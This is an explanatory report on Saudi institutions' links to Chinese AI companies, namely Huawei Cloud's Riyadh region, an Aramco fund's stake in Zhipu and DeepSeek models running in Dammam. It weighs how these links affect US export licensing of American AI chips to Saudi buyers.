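# Saudi Arabia's ties to Chinese AI: Huawei Cloud, Zhipu and DeepSeek, and the American chip negotiations

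## The Saudi institutions, the Chinese companies and the American chip rules

Saudi Arabia gets its artificial intelligence from both China and the United States. Saudi organisations rent cloud computing from Chinese providers and run Chinese AI models, and a fund owned by the state oil company reportedly holds shares in a Chinese AI developer. Saudi Arabia also wants American chips, the specialised processors used to train and run such models. American firms need the US government's permission to ship advanced chips there, and the government also wants to prevent China from getting them. Saudi purchases from China have therefore become an issue in the debate over which American chips the country may buy.

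Three Chinese companies come up most often: Huawei, Zhipu and DeepSeek. Huawei operates data centres in Riyadh. The Saudi fund reportedly invested in Zhipu, a Beijing developer, in 2024. According to announcements in 2025, DeepSeek models run in the oil company's data centres in Dammam, on the Gulf coast. The Saudi institutions are harder to tell apart because the same state backs nearly all of them and the ownership changed as recently as November 2026.

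### Who owns what on the Saudi side

Aramco, the oil company, is listed on the Saudi exchange, but private investors hold very few of its shares. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the government held 81.48% at the end of that year and the public held 2.48%. Nearly all the rest was a 16% block that includes the shares held by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the country's sovereign wealth fund, and by companies PIF owns.

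Aramco Digital is Aramco's technology subsidiary. In 2023, when it was new, TelecomTV expected it to concentrate on private 5G networks for other companies (*Tareq Amin joins Aramco Digital as CEO*). It still works in telecoms, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *New Aramco Digital Network to Enable Secure Industrial Connectivity across Saudi Arabia* describes its plans for a national radio network for industry. Aramco Digital also planned an AI data centre in Dammam with Groq, an American chip start-up. According to Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, the centre would be the world's largest for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

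Aramco invests in start-ups through another subsidiary, Aramco Ventures. One of its funds, Prosperity7, invests in technology companies outside the energy business. When Aramco formally launched the fund with $1 billion, it had offices in Beijing, Shanghai, Palo Alto and New York (Energy Review MENA, *Aramco officially announces launch of $1bn Prosperity7 Ventures at LEAP2022*, 2022), so looking for Chinese start-ups was part of its work from the beginning. Aramco raised the total allotted to Aramco Ventures from $3 billion to $7 billion in January 2024 (Aramco, 2024). Prosperity7 may have since grown to $3 billion, according to the investor database Altss (*Prosperity7*).

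PIF, the state's other large pool of money, reported assets of more than $900 billion (PIF, 2026). It already had an AI company, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), when it launched Humain in May 2025. Humain, chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, was set up to build data centres, sell cloud services and develop models, including an Arabic language model called ALLaM. That October PIF announced that Humain had taken over SCAI, which PIF had wholly owned (PIF, 2025). TelecomTV reported in *Telecom vets join Tareq Amin at Saudi’s new AI venture* that George Nazi, a senior SCAI executive, had also moved to Humain.

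Humain is the main Saudi buyer of American AI chips. In the week Humain launched, Nvidia agreed to supply it with several hundred thousand processors over five years, starting with 18,000. Nvidia's rival AMD announced a joint investment with Humain of up to $10 billion. Aramco Digital signed agreements with Nvidia and another American chip designer, Qualcomm, in the same few days, according to TelecomTV's *What’s up with… Humain, Tareq Amin, US chip vendors, Deutsche Telekom* (2025). By September 2026 Humain was preparing to sell shares to the public, although Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) gave no date or size for the offering.

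Aramco and Humain are separate companies, and for Humain's first seventeen months Aramco owned none of it. On 1 November 2026, Aramco completed its purchase of 49%, leaving PIF with 51%, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus "AI, compute, and digital assets", according to the joint press release reproduced in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). The release doesn't list those assets, so it is unclear whether Humain now owns Aramco Digital's data centres in Dammam, the announced home of DeepSeek's models.

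The reported Zhipu investment and the DeepSeek deployment both came from Aramco's side, before Humain existed, while most of the American chip orders are Humain's. Treating Saudi Arabia as a single buyer therefore wrongly attributes Aramco's Chinese partners to Humain. The two companies are still connected, since they have the same ultimate owner and one now owns shares in the other.

Tareq Amin, a Jordanian-American telecoms engineer and manager, has led both Aramco Digital, from late 2023, and Humain, from May 2025. The Milken Institute's *Tareq Amin* lists T-Mobile, Huawei, the Indian operator Reliance Jio and the Japanese group Rakuten among his earlier employers. At Huawei he was a vice president in the division that sells to phone operators. That job alone is weak evidence of anything, because Huawei was then a normal supplier to operators in much of the world. Aramco Digital has since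 had two more chief executives, Nabil Al-Nuaim and then Ashraf AlTahini, who came up through Aramco's research and oilfield technology units, as People Matters reported in *Aramco Digital appoints Dr Ashraf AlTahini as CEO succeeding Nabil Al Nuaim*.

The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology sets telecoms and digital policy and tries to attract foreign technology companies. In May 2025, for example, it joined Humain and Qualcomm in a plan for a chip design centre. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, also a government body, wrote the national AI strategy and had its own order for up to 5,000 Nvidia processors.

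### Huawei, Zhipu and DeepSeek

Huawei, based in Shenzhen, is best known for telecoms equipment and phones. It also designs Ascend, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, and rents out computing, storage and software through Huawei Cloud. Its Riyadh site is a cloud region, a group of data centres in one area that provides these services. Customers who use it can keep their data in Saudi Arabia.

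Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, develops the GLM family of AI models. It also uses the name Z.ai and trades on the Hong Kong exchange as Knowledge Atlas Technology.

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, became widely known in January 2025, when it released a model that came close to the best American ones of the time in mathematics and programming. It publishes its models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines without signing a contract with DeepSeek or sending it any data. News that a Saudi data centre runs DeepSeek's models is therefore not enough to establish whether the companies are close partners or have no dealings at all.

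### The American licence

An export licence is the US government's permission to ship controlled goods to a particular destination. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China by requiring a licence for them. American companies have also needed a licence to sell such chips to Saudi Arabia since 2023, when the department extended the requirement to several dozen more countries, partly for fear that chips would reach China through them.

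In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to add a worldwide framework with three tiers to the existing licence requirement. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and a few others could buy practically none. Saudi Arabia was in the large middle tier, where buyers needed licences and the number of chips was capped. The Trump administration withdrew the framework, including the caps, in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with it. The older licence requirement stayed, so Humain's orders that month were statements of intent until the Commerce Department approved shipments. It later began to do so, with security conditions.

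The Entity List works differently because it applies to named organisations wherever they are. Nobody may supply controlled American technology to an organisation on this Commerce Department list without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025. A listing does not in itself forbid a Saudi fund from owning Zhipu's shares or a Saudi ministry from renting Huawei's servers. Such ties can be lawful, but American officials can still count them against a Saudi buyer when deciding on a chip licence.

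### Why Saudi buyers turned to China

The current ties took shape around Xi Jinping's visit to Saudi Arabia in December 2022, when the Saudi side signed a memorandum with Huawei on cloud computing, AI and high-tech infrastructure for Saudi cities. The memorandum was part of a broader strategic partnership agreement between the two countries, according to El Kadi's *Local Agency Is Shaping China’s Digital Footprint in the Gulf* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Non-binding memoranda like this are the usual instrument of the Digital Silk Road, China's programme for exporting networks, data centres and software. The Huawei memorandum is good evidence of both sides' intentions, but the cloud region Huawei opened in Riyadh in 2023 is better evidence of cooperation in practice.

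Energy remains by far the largest part of the economic relationship between Saudi Arabia and China. Saudi Arabia supplied 17% of China's crude imports in 2023, worth about $53.8 billion. Technology ties build on that trade. Gulf governments had wanted their own digital industries since the oil price fell in 2014, and Chinese technology firms were looking for new markets.

The most obvious reason for choosing Chinese companies is price. El Kadi cites analysts who estimate that Chinese digital technology costs roughly 30% less than its competitors, though the gap varies by type of product. This figure is a rule of thumb and may not hold for any particular Saudi contract. Part of the advantage comes from financing, because a Chinese company designs and builds the project and a Chinese bank lends the money for it with state backing.

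Chinese companies also benefited from their willingness to build inside the country. Saudi law requires companies to store personal data within the kingdom and sets strict conditions for sending it abroad, so a foreign provider without local data centres has little to offer a bank or a ministry. Alibaba Cloud met this demand early through a joint venture with Saudi partners. Chinese companies also adapted their products to local wishes and offered training. For instance, when the government wanted to improve the pilgrimage to Mecca, Huawei proposed phone apps and internet and television channels.

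Some analysts argue instead that authoritarian governments buy from China for political reasons, because Chinese firms bring a system of surveillance and control with them. El Kadi, who interviewed policymakers and managers at Chinese and American technology firms, disagrees. El Kadi argues that both groups of companies obey local law, including requests for users' data, and that Gulf governments decide how to use the technology. Surveillance remains a concern, since El Kadi accepts that Gulf rulers admire China's mix of fast digital growth and tight control. But the argument weakens the idea that a Huawei contract shows political allegiance, because an Amazon contract in Riyadh comes with much the same obligations.

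In El Kadi's reading, American firms dominate the Gulf's cloud market, and the Gulf states have used the American-Chinese rivalry to get more out of both sides. The main example is Amazon's announcement in March 2024 that it would spend more than $5.3 billion on a Saudi cloud region, which El Kadi attributes to fear of losing ground to Chinese competitors. That motive is plausible, though the large and growing market would have been enough reason to invest.

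In telecoms hardware, by contrast, Chinese goods made up almost 80% of the Gulf states' imports of mobile base stations between 2018 and 2023, when those states built their 5G networks. The figure comes from Leber's analysis of trade statistics in *Imports and Influence* (2025), another Carnegie study, and covers six countries, so the Saudi share may be higher or lower. Leber also gives a commercial explanation, that Chinese suppliers typically offered steep discounts on equipment of adequate quality. The same thing happened with cars, where the Chinese brands' share of Gulf imports by value rose from almost nothing to nearly 14% in about a decade.

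Analysts disagree about whether American chips can loosen these ties. Soliman, writing while the three-tier framework still stood, argued that caps on chip sales would give the market to Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, and that Washington should instead offer Riyadh broad access in return for binding security commitments. Leber expects much less from such a bargain, because Gulf rulers rely on the United States for defence and on China for a huge range of affordable goods, and a chip deal changes neither. Leber cites the United Arab Emirates, where the AI company G42 promised to remove Huawei's equipment and sell its Chinese holdings to win approval for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, but sold those holdings to an Emirati firm whose parent company has the same chairman as G42.

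Later events at Humain fit Leber's view better. In September 2026, well after its American chip agreements, the company unveiled humain-m3, an Arabic language model it had commissioned from MiniMax, a Chinese developer (TradeArabia, *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax*, 2026).

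## Huawei Cloud in Riyadh and the other Chinese clouds

Huawei launched its Riyadh cloud region on 4 September 2023, nine months after Saudi officials signed the cloud memorandum during Xi's visit. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology sponsored the launch event. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China's Huawei Opens Cloud Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2023) quoted the vice minister, Haitham Al-Ohali, calling Huawei "a proud partner in our country's technological progress". In February 2023, Huawei had promised to invest $400 million in the region over five years, less than a tenth of what Amazon later announced for its own Saudi region. It is unclear how much of the money Huawei has spent.

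### What Huawei runs in Riyadh

Huawei divides the region into three availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and network connections. A bank can keep a live copy of its payments database in each zone, so if a fire or power cut stops one site, the other two carry on. The bank has to set up and pay for those copies itself. The zones don't protect it from a software fault that affects all three sites or an administrator who deletes the data everywhere.

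The three zones may not all have been running when the region opened. In Gulf Business' *Huawei Cloud commits to accelerate realisation of Saudi Vision 2030* (2024), Roy Luo, a Huawei Cloud manager, spoke of expanding the region from one zone to three. At the launch, Data Center Dynamics' *Huawei launches Saudi cloud region in Riyadh* (2023) placed the region in a data centre belonging to center3, a subsidiary of the state-controlled telecoms operator stc. Huawei therefore runs at least part of its cloud in a Saudi company's building.

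Most other details of the service come only from Huawei. In its launch release, Huawei Cloud (2023) announced 68 services for managing data, building applications and using AI. It also announced connections to the networks of stc, Zain and Mobily, the main Saudi telecom operators, and promised to store data locally, as Saudi rules require. Customers would get access to Pangu 3.0, Huawei's family of AI models, which it adapts to industries such as finance, government and manufacturing. By late 2025 the Riyadh cloud region offered more than 100 services, according to AI Magazine (2025).

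### A licence for top-secret data

Saudi Arabia's Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) classifies cloud companies by the data they may handle. A Class A company may handle only public government data, Class B adds confidential data, and Class C adds secret and top-secret data (CST, *Registered Cloud Computing Services Providers*). Huawei Cloud had a Class C licence by January 2024 (Gulf Business, *Huawei advances Saudi cloud operation with new licence*, 2024). The National Cybersecurity Authority had evaluated it against the kingdom's security rules beforehand (Intelligent CIO Middle East, *Huawei Cloud authorised to handle Saudi govt data*). In December 2024, Huawei also joined a framework agreement that lets government bodies buy its cloud services directly (Zawya, *Huawei Cloud enables Saudi Arabia's path to AI leadership at LEAP 2025*, 2025).

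The licence is good evidence that Saudi regulators are willing to trust Huawei with state secrets, but not that any ministry has put secrets on its cloud. Huawei counted "government agencies" among its 300 Saudi customers in 2024 but didn't name them. By early 2025 it was claiming more than 1,000 customers for the Riyadh region. The two figures may not be comparable, because the region also serves other countries in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa.

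The closest evidence of a named government customer is the list of speakers at Huawei's Riyadh conference in September 2024. The agenda for Huawei Cloud's *Summit Saudi Arabia 2024* (2024) included the head of the Digital Government Authority's cloud office, who was to speak about getting public bodies to adopt cloud computing, and the chief information officer of the Saudi Olympic and Paralympic committee. Officials speak at suppliers' conferences for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that either organisation rents anything from Huawei.

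### What local storage settles

Keeping data in Riyadh puts it within reach of Saudi courts and inspectors and helps customers comply with Saudi limits on sending personal data abroad. Applications also respond faster because requests travel a shorter distance. But who can read the data depends largely on who runs the computers.

A cloud operator runs the software that divides each physical server among customers, along with the login system, the internal network and usually the backups. It knows who its customers are, how much computing they use, when they use it and which internet addresses connect to their systems. Whether it can also read customers' files depends on encryption. If a ministry encrypts a file before uploading it and keeps the key in its own building, Huawei can't read the file. Many cloud customers let the operator manage their keys because it is more convenient, which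 may give the operator the technical means to decrypt their files.

Encryption helps less when the cloud has to process the data. To search a database or run an AI model on a document, a server normally decrypts the material into its memory, where someone with full control of the server can copy it. Some newer processors reduce this risk by keeping memory encrypted during processing, but the customer then has to trust the processor's design. The operator can also change the software through updates or cut off the service. A landlord such as center3 controls the doors and the electricity, which gives it much less access to the data than Huawei has.

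The operator's home government may also demand access to data. China's intelligence law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities, with a court order, obtain data that American providers control, wherever they store it. Storing data in Riyadh therefore doesn't by itself put it beyond Beijing's reach if Huawei operates the cloud, or beyond Washington's if Amazon does. If Saudi law forbids the company to comply, it has to break one country's law or the other's.

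Saudi regulation considers control as well as location. A provider has to register if it "directly or effectively controls" the data centre or critical infrastructure behind its service, according to Huawei Cloud's *Frequently asked questions about the Saudi Arabia Class C License*. Knowing who holds the encryption keys for government customers and whether engineers in China can log in to the servers would show much more about the risk in Riyadh, but Huawei's announcements about the region cover neither. All of this concerns what an operator is able to do and is not evidence that Huawei has misused its access.

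### Huawei's offer of AI chips

A cloud region can run without AI chips. Websites, databases and storage use ordinary processors, and a customer in Riyadh can use an AI model running in another country. Huawei's managers promoted "Ascend AI cloud services" to Saudi customers in 2024, but they didn't say whether any Ascend chips were in Riyadh. The region's existence therefore doesn't prove that Saudi Arabia uses Chinese AI chips.

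US export rules also limit Chinese companies' ability to fill their Saudi data centres with Nvidia's best processors. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or to its subsidiaries, wherever the chips are going. American officials restated this rule in May 2026 after doubts about purchases through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, Quartz (2026) reported. They allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using chips they already had, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

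Bloomberg's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025), citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reports that Huawei tried to sell its own chips to Saudi Arabia that year. According to them, Huawei offered the Ascend 910B, an older chip, in the low thousands. It also offered remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system in China built from the more advanced Ascend 910C, because it had too few 910Cs to export. A Saudi customer using that system would have to send its data to China, giving up the main benefit of a cloud region in Riyadh.

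None of these approaches had produced a final deal by July 2025. One person described talks with the Saudi Data and AI Authority as advanced, while a spokesperson for the authority called the matter "outside our current scope" and declined to comment. Huawei also declined to comment. No sale has been publicly reported since. One may still have taken place, since neither side would have much reason to announce it, but the evidence supports only an offer.

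The quantities Huawei offered were small. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had just made deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years, while a senior American official put Huawei's total output of AI chips for 2025 at 200,000, most of them for China. Bloomberg reported that officials in Washington disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted to approve American sales quickly, before Huawei could lock in customers and send larger shipments later. Others thought such a modest offer showed that the United States could take its time and insist on strict security conditions. The second group seems to have had the better argument about 2025, when Huawei had little to sell. Whether the first group was right to worry about later years depends on how fast Huawei's production grows.

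### The American warning about Ascend

A Saudi buyer of Ascend chips would also have run a legal risk. On 13 May 2025, the week of Humain's launch, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a warning about the chips, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). It argues that Chinese companies probably designed the chips with American software or had them made on machines based on American technology. The companies would therefore have needed US licences to send the designs to the factory and to get the finished chips back. If they had no licences, they probably broke American export law before the chips reached any customer.

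General Prohibition 10 also applies to customers. It bars anyone from buying, using, storing, financing or servicing a controlled item if they know such a violation has taken place or is about to. By publishing its suspicions, BIS made it much harder for a buyer to plead ignorance. It named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and said the list was not exhaustive. The penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. The Saudi Data and AI Authority had its own order for Nvidia processors, so losing export privileges could have harmed it far more than a few thousand Ascend chips were worth. BIS made an exception only for companies that obtain a chip to test what it can do.

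The Commerce Department initially announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American rules, but it removed that phrase after Beijing protested. The revised press release, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), describes the guidance only as "alerting industry to the risks" of using Chinese chips.

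The change mattered less than it might seem, because the guidance still addresses "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad". Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, also reads it as a notice to companies outside the United States. A Saudi organisation that installed 910B chips in Riyadh would still be taking the risk. The position is less clear for one that rented CloudMatrix over the internet, because BIS didn't explain whether the prohibition on "use" covers remote use of chips that stay in China.

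### Tencent, ByteDance and the agreements of 2026

Huawei now has Chinese competition in Riyadh. In September 2025, executives of Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, told Arab News that the company was still finishing its first Middle Eastern cloud region and seeking approval to serve public and private customers (*Tencent Cloud accelerates Saudi expansion with new data region, AI services*, 2025). Tencent later reported launching two Saudi availability zones in 2025. In 2026 it obtained a Class C licence, the same class as Huawei's, according to Arabian Reseller's *Tencent Cloud Partners with TruKKer* (2026).

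Tencent has named private companies that use its cloud or plan to. TruKKer, a freight company, agreed to move its platform to the Saudi region. HooLive, a Saudi live-streaming service, has moved its databases and video to Tencent Cloud, according to Telecompaper's *Tencent Cloud powers Saudi streaming platform HooLive*, but it isn't clear whether HooLive uses the Riyadh site. Arabian Reseller describes more than $150 million from Tencent as a commitment, while Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes $150 million as already invested. Tencent was expanding its infrastructure in Riyadh by November 2026, according to Jambi's *Tencent Cloud expands Riyadh infrastructure amid global AI growth* (2026).

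ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is at an earlier stage. Its business cloud, BytePlus, announced a plan to build a Saudi cloud region with the operator Mobily at LEAP, the technology conference held in Riyadh from 31 August to 3 September 2026. Mobily will provide the data centres, and BytePlus will provide the cloud and AI software. The investment is $120–150 million according to *Mobily, BytePlus announce $120–150mn cloud investment in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026), but more than $150 million according to the ministry's *LEAP 2026 Day Two* (MCIT, 2026). The partners have named government bodies among their intended customers.

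American companies still dominate the Saudi technology industry, according to Semafor. But Huawei had a lead of about three years over two of the largest, Microsoft and Amazon, in opening a Saudi cloud region. MCIT's *LEAP 2026 Concludes with Nearly $15 Billion in Investments, Agreements* (2026) lists Microsoft's region for November 2026 and Amazon's for December.

In June 2026 NHC Innovation, part of Saudi Arabia's state-owned National Housing Company, signed "strategic partnership agreements" with Huawei, ByteDance and the computer maker Lenovo in Shenzhen. Together the agreements cover AI, data centres, training and smart cities, according to Saudi Press Agency's *NHC Innovation Signs Strategic Agreements with Chinese Companies*. Gulf Construction reported that ByteDance's part includes AI strategies, models and applications. The contracts from the same visit, worth 1.9 billion riyals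 ($507 million), were for housing and construction, according to Chang, in *Saudi Arabia signs construction, smart-city deals with Chinese firms as cooperation grows*.

The data centre part could matter most. At LEAP, NHC Innovation announced $880 million of its own data centres in a development called Khuzam Digital Valley, with a planned capacity of 65 megawatts by 2033. The ministry's announcement doesn't name an equipment supplier. If the June agreement leads to a large order for Huawei, this project is a plausible place for it.

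The communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, met Huawei's David Wang in Shenzhen in July and discussed expanding cooperation in AI and cloud computing. On the same trip he discussed inference chips with another Chinese company, Intellifusion. The ministry's *Communications Minister Meets with Chinese Tech Giants* (MCIT, 2026) reports both conversations but announces no contract. The Huawei meeting shows that the ministry was still publicly courting the company more than a year after the American warning about Ascend.

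Huawei then promoted its Atlas SuperPoD, which can link up to 8,192 of its AI processors, at LEAP, according to Arabian Reseller's *Huawei Highlights Full-Stack AI Strategy for Saudi Arabia at LEAP 2026* (2026). One full-size system would probably contain more chips than Huawei was offering Saudi buyers in 2025, so its ambitions in the kingdom appear to have grown. Huawei announced no Saudi buyer. Humain is unlikely to buy one, since its chief executive promised in October 2025 not to buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Any other buyer would have to consider the BIS guidance, which applies to every Chinese chip above the American performance threshold, including models that BIS didn't list.

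## Aramco's two links: the Zhipu investment and the DeepSeek deployment

Unlike Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance, which bring Chinese services to Saudi Arabia, Zhipu received Saudi money, through the Aramco Ventures fund Prosperity7. For a year and a half, the public evidence for the investment came from unnamed sources. Zhipu's prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale, published in December 2025, lists the fund as a shareholder with a little over 1% of the company.

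### How much of Zhipu the fund bought

The Financial Times broke the story in May 2024. It cited informed sources who said Prosperity7 was a minority investor in a $400 million funding round that valued Zhipu at nearly $3 billion, according to Zawya. Bloomberg followed on 31 May, citing its own unnamed sources. Its story, carried by Bloomberg Law as *Saudi Fund Joins $400 Million Financing for China AI Firm Zhipu* (2024), described Prosperity7 as the first known foreign backer of a major Chinese developer of generative AI. Zhipu declined to comment and Aramco had no immediate comment, according to the longer version in Gulf News, *Aramco-owned Saudi fund joins $400 million financing for China AI firm Zhipu*. At the time, Washington was slowing licences for large AI chip sales to the Gulf.

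Neither the Zawya summary nor the Bloomberg story gave Prosperity7's contribution. By their figures, the whole round was worth about 13% of the company. Other investors took part, so Prosperity7 must have bought less than that.

According to Zhipu's prospectus, Prosperity7 paid 213.03 million yuan in a financing round that Zhipu completed in November 2024. That is exactly $30 million at 7.101 yuan to the dollar, so the fund probably agreed on a round sum in dollars. It invested through P7 China Holdings PCC, a Guernsey company wholly owned by Aramco Ventures. The $30 million bought about 1.6% of Zhipu. Zhipu then issued more shares to other investors, which reduced the fund's stake to 1.23% before the Hong Kong share sale and 1.13% after it.

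The prospectus confirms the investment but doesn't match the rest of the press reports. The November round raised about $190 million, not the reported $400 million, and valued Zhipu at about $1.9 billion, not nearly $3 billion. The unnamed sources may have combined it with the previous round, completed in August 2024, since the two together raised about $360 million. The reported valuation is close to the one Zhipu used for its next round, which began closing in December 2024. The prospectus is the better source for the size of the deal because Zhipu was legally responsible for its accuracy.

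The $30 million was less than half of one per cent of the $7 billion Aramco had set aside for Aramco Ventures. It was also small relative to Zhipu's spending. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports research and development spending of 2.2 billion yuan for 2024, so the Saudi money would have covered about five weeks of it. Investors put 8.36 billion yuan into Zhipu before the share sale, and about 2.5% of that came from Prosperity7.

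The fund did, however, buy new shares from Zhipu itself, so its money went to the company rather than to a previous shareholder. Zhipu used its investors' money for research, equipment and running costs, which means Prosperity7 helped to finance that work directly, if only by a small amount. A Beijing city government fund and an affiliate of the payments company Ant Group also invested in that part of the round. Each put in 200 million yuan, slightly less than the Saudi fund.

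### What a stake of about 1% gives Aramco

Prosperity7 is a minority shareholder with votes in proportion to its shares, so it can't choose Zhipu's management or direct its research on its own. Zhipu's founders and the employee shareholding vehicles they control held about 30% after the share sale, more than 25 times as much as Prosperity7. Chinese company law lets a shareholder with at least 1% put a proposal to the general meeting, and the fund held just over that when Zhipu listed, but any proposal would need other shareholders' votes to pass.

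Zhipu's early investors had special rights, which can matter more than votes. These included rights to information about the business, protection against dilution and the right to nominate directors. The prospectus describes them for the investors as a group, so it is unclear which ones Prosperity7 held. The only investor nominee it identifies on the board came from Legend Capital, a Chinese venture firm. All the special rights were due to end when the shares began trading, so since then Prosperity7 should have had the same rights as anyone else with that many shares.

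Owning shares also doesn't entitle Aramco to use Zhipu's technology. A Saudi company can buy access to a GLM model or download one of Zhipu's open-weight versions without being a shareholder. The prospectus and the annual results don't name a Saudi customer. The results do describe a plan to sell "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems that a foreign country can run for itself, which is close to what the Saudi government wants. Aramco could use its connections to help Zhipu make such a sale, but there is no public evidence that it has.

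Before Prosperity7 bought into Zhipu, US officials had reportedly made the fund sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian start-up designing AI chips. Bloomberg reported the forced sale in November 2023, citing unnamed people. Officials could do this because Washington can review foreign investments in American companies on security grounds, but it has no such power over a Guernsey company that buys shares in a Beijing one. To oppose the Zhipu investment, it would have to use something else that Aramco wants, such as chip licences, as leverage.

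### Zhipu on the Entity List and the stock exchange

The Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List on 16 January 2025, about two months after Zhipu completed the funding round that included Prosperity7. The department said their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu said this had no factual basis. Prosperity7 invested before the listing, but Zhipu had Chinese state investors from early on, and American officials were already worried about Chinese AI.

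Prosperity7 could keep its shares after the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, but a company such as Aramco Digital would need an American licence to pass controlled Nvidia processors on to Zhipu. Zhipu argues in its prospectus, based on the department's guidance at the time, that the restrictions don't automatically cover companies in its group that are legally separate from those on the list.

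Zhipu has responded partly by adapting its models to Chinese chips. In its 2025 results, the company, formally Knowledge Atlas Technology, says it designs software and hardware together and claims that its models run about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on the best foreign ones. This is the company's own assessment, and it covers inference but not training, which is harder. Still, the investment may matter more than the size of the stake suggests, because software that works well on Chinese chips makes those chips more attractive to other buyers, including buyers in the Gulf.

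Prosperity7 could have sold its stake before Zhipu's listing. In August 2025, three months after Humain announced its American chip orders, several of Zhipu's early investors sold shares privately. At the price one of them received, the Saudi fund's stake would have sold for about 240 million yuan, a modest profit. The prospectus doesn't list Prosperity7 among the sellers, so the fund kept its whole stake for the rest of 2025, while Zhipu was on the Entity List and Saudi companies were asking Washington for chips. Its reason may have been purely financial, since Zhipu was preparing to list and its investors could expect a higher price.

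Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It sold them at HK$116.20 each, which valued the company at $6.7 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to 640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The law firm Linklaters (2026), which advised Zhipu, describes this as the first stock market listing of a large AI model developer anywhere. Linklaters also reported that eleven investors had committed in advance to buy more than HK$2.98 billion of the shares, about two-thirds of the offering.

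At the offer price, Prosperity7's 4,953,900 shares were worth about $74 million. The price then rose steeply. On one trading day in 2026, the financial data site etnet showed it at HK$923, which made the holding worth about $585 million, nearly twenty times what the fund had paid. Zhipu used the high price to raise another $4 billion in July by selling new shares, which will have reduced the Saudi percentage a little further. The company was still making heavy losses, with a loss of 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan.

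This gain is on paper. Chinese law bars investors from selling pre-listing shares for twelve months, so Prosperity7 can't sell on the exchange until January 2027. The fund's continued ownership during 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what Aramco wants. Whether it sells once the restriction ends will be more informative, though a sale could be profit-taking rather than a concession to Washington.

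### DeepSeek's models in Dammam

It was announced at the LEAP conference in Riyadh on 9 February 2025 that DeepSeek's models were running in Aramco Digital's data centres in Dammam. DeepSeek had released R1, the model that made it famous, less than three weeks earlier. R1's licence lets anyone use, modify and sell it.

Ahmad Al-Khowaiter, Aramco's executive vice president for technology and innovation, also talked about DeepSeek at the conference but did not mention the deployment. He cited the Chinese company as a sign that AI might need less computing power than Aramco had thought, and that ordinary businesses could build capable models of their own. He then described the models Aramco had developed itself (Al-Khowaiter, 2025, *Remarks by Ahmad O. Al-Khowaiter at LEAP 2025*). Aramco was already using one of these, aramcoMETABRAIN, with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model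 learns in training, and was developing a version with a trillion.

The speech is consistent with the announcement, because Aramco Digital is a separate subsidiary that sells to other companies. But Al-Khowaiter left DeepSeek out of his list of Aramco's AI achievements, which suggests that DeepSeek's models weren't central to the oil company's own work at the time.

It is unclear which DeepSeek model Aramco Digital installed. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek also published six much smaller and considerably less capable models under the R1 name, which it made by further training existing Alibaba and Meta models on R1's answers. The smallest can run on a laptop. A data centre running any of the seven could truthfully announce that it was running DeepSeek.

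It is also unclear which chips DeepSeek ran on. Al-Khowaiter mentioned several Nvidia SuperPODs, which are large clusters of AI processors, and a supercomputer called Dammam 7. Aramco Digital's inference centre with the American start-up Groq opened at the same conference. It has 19,000 Groq chips, and Al-Khowaiter described it as delivered on time and on budget. He didn't connect the centre to DeepSeek, and the fact that both were in Dammam doesn't show that the model ran on Groq's chips.

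The most important unknown is what part DeepSeek itself played. Al-Khowaiter mentioned no agreement between the companies, and R1's licence made one unnecessary. The simplest explanation is that Aramco Digital ran the published weights without DeepSeek's help, but this is an inference.

### Where a question goes

Suppose an engineer at a Saudi refinery pastes a maintenance report into a chat window connected to a DeepSeek model in Dammam and asks why a pump keeps failing. The text travels over a Saudi network to Aramco Digital's server, which stores the model's weights and uses them to compute an answer. The answer returns over the same network, and nothing is sent to DeepSeek. The server may keep a record of the conversation, and Aramco Digital decides how long to keep it and who can read it.

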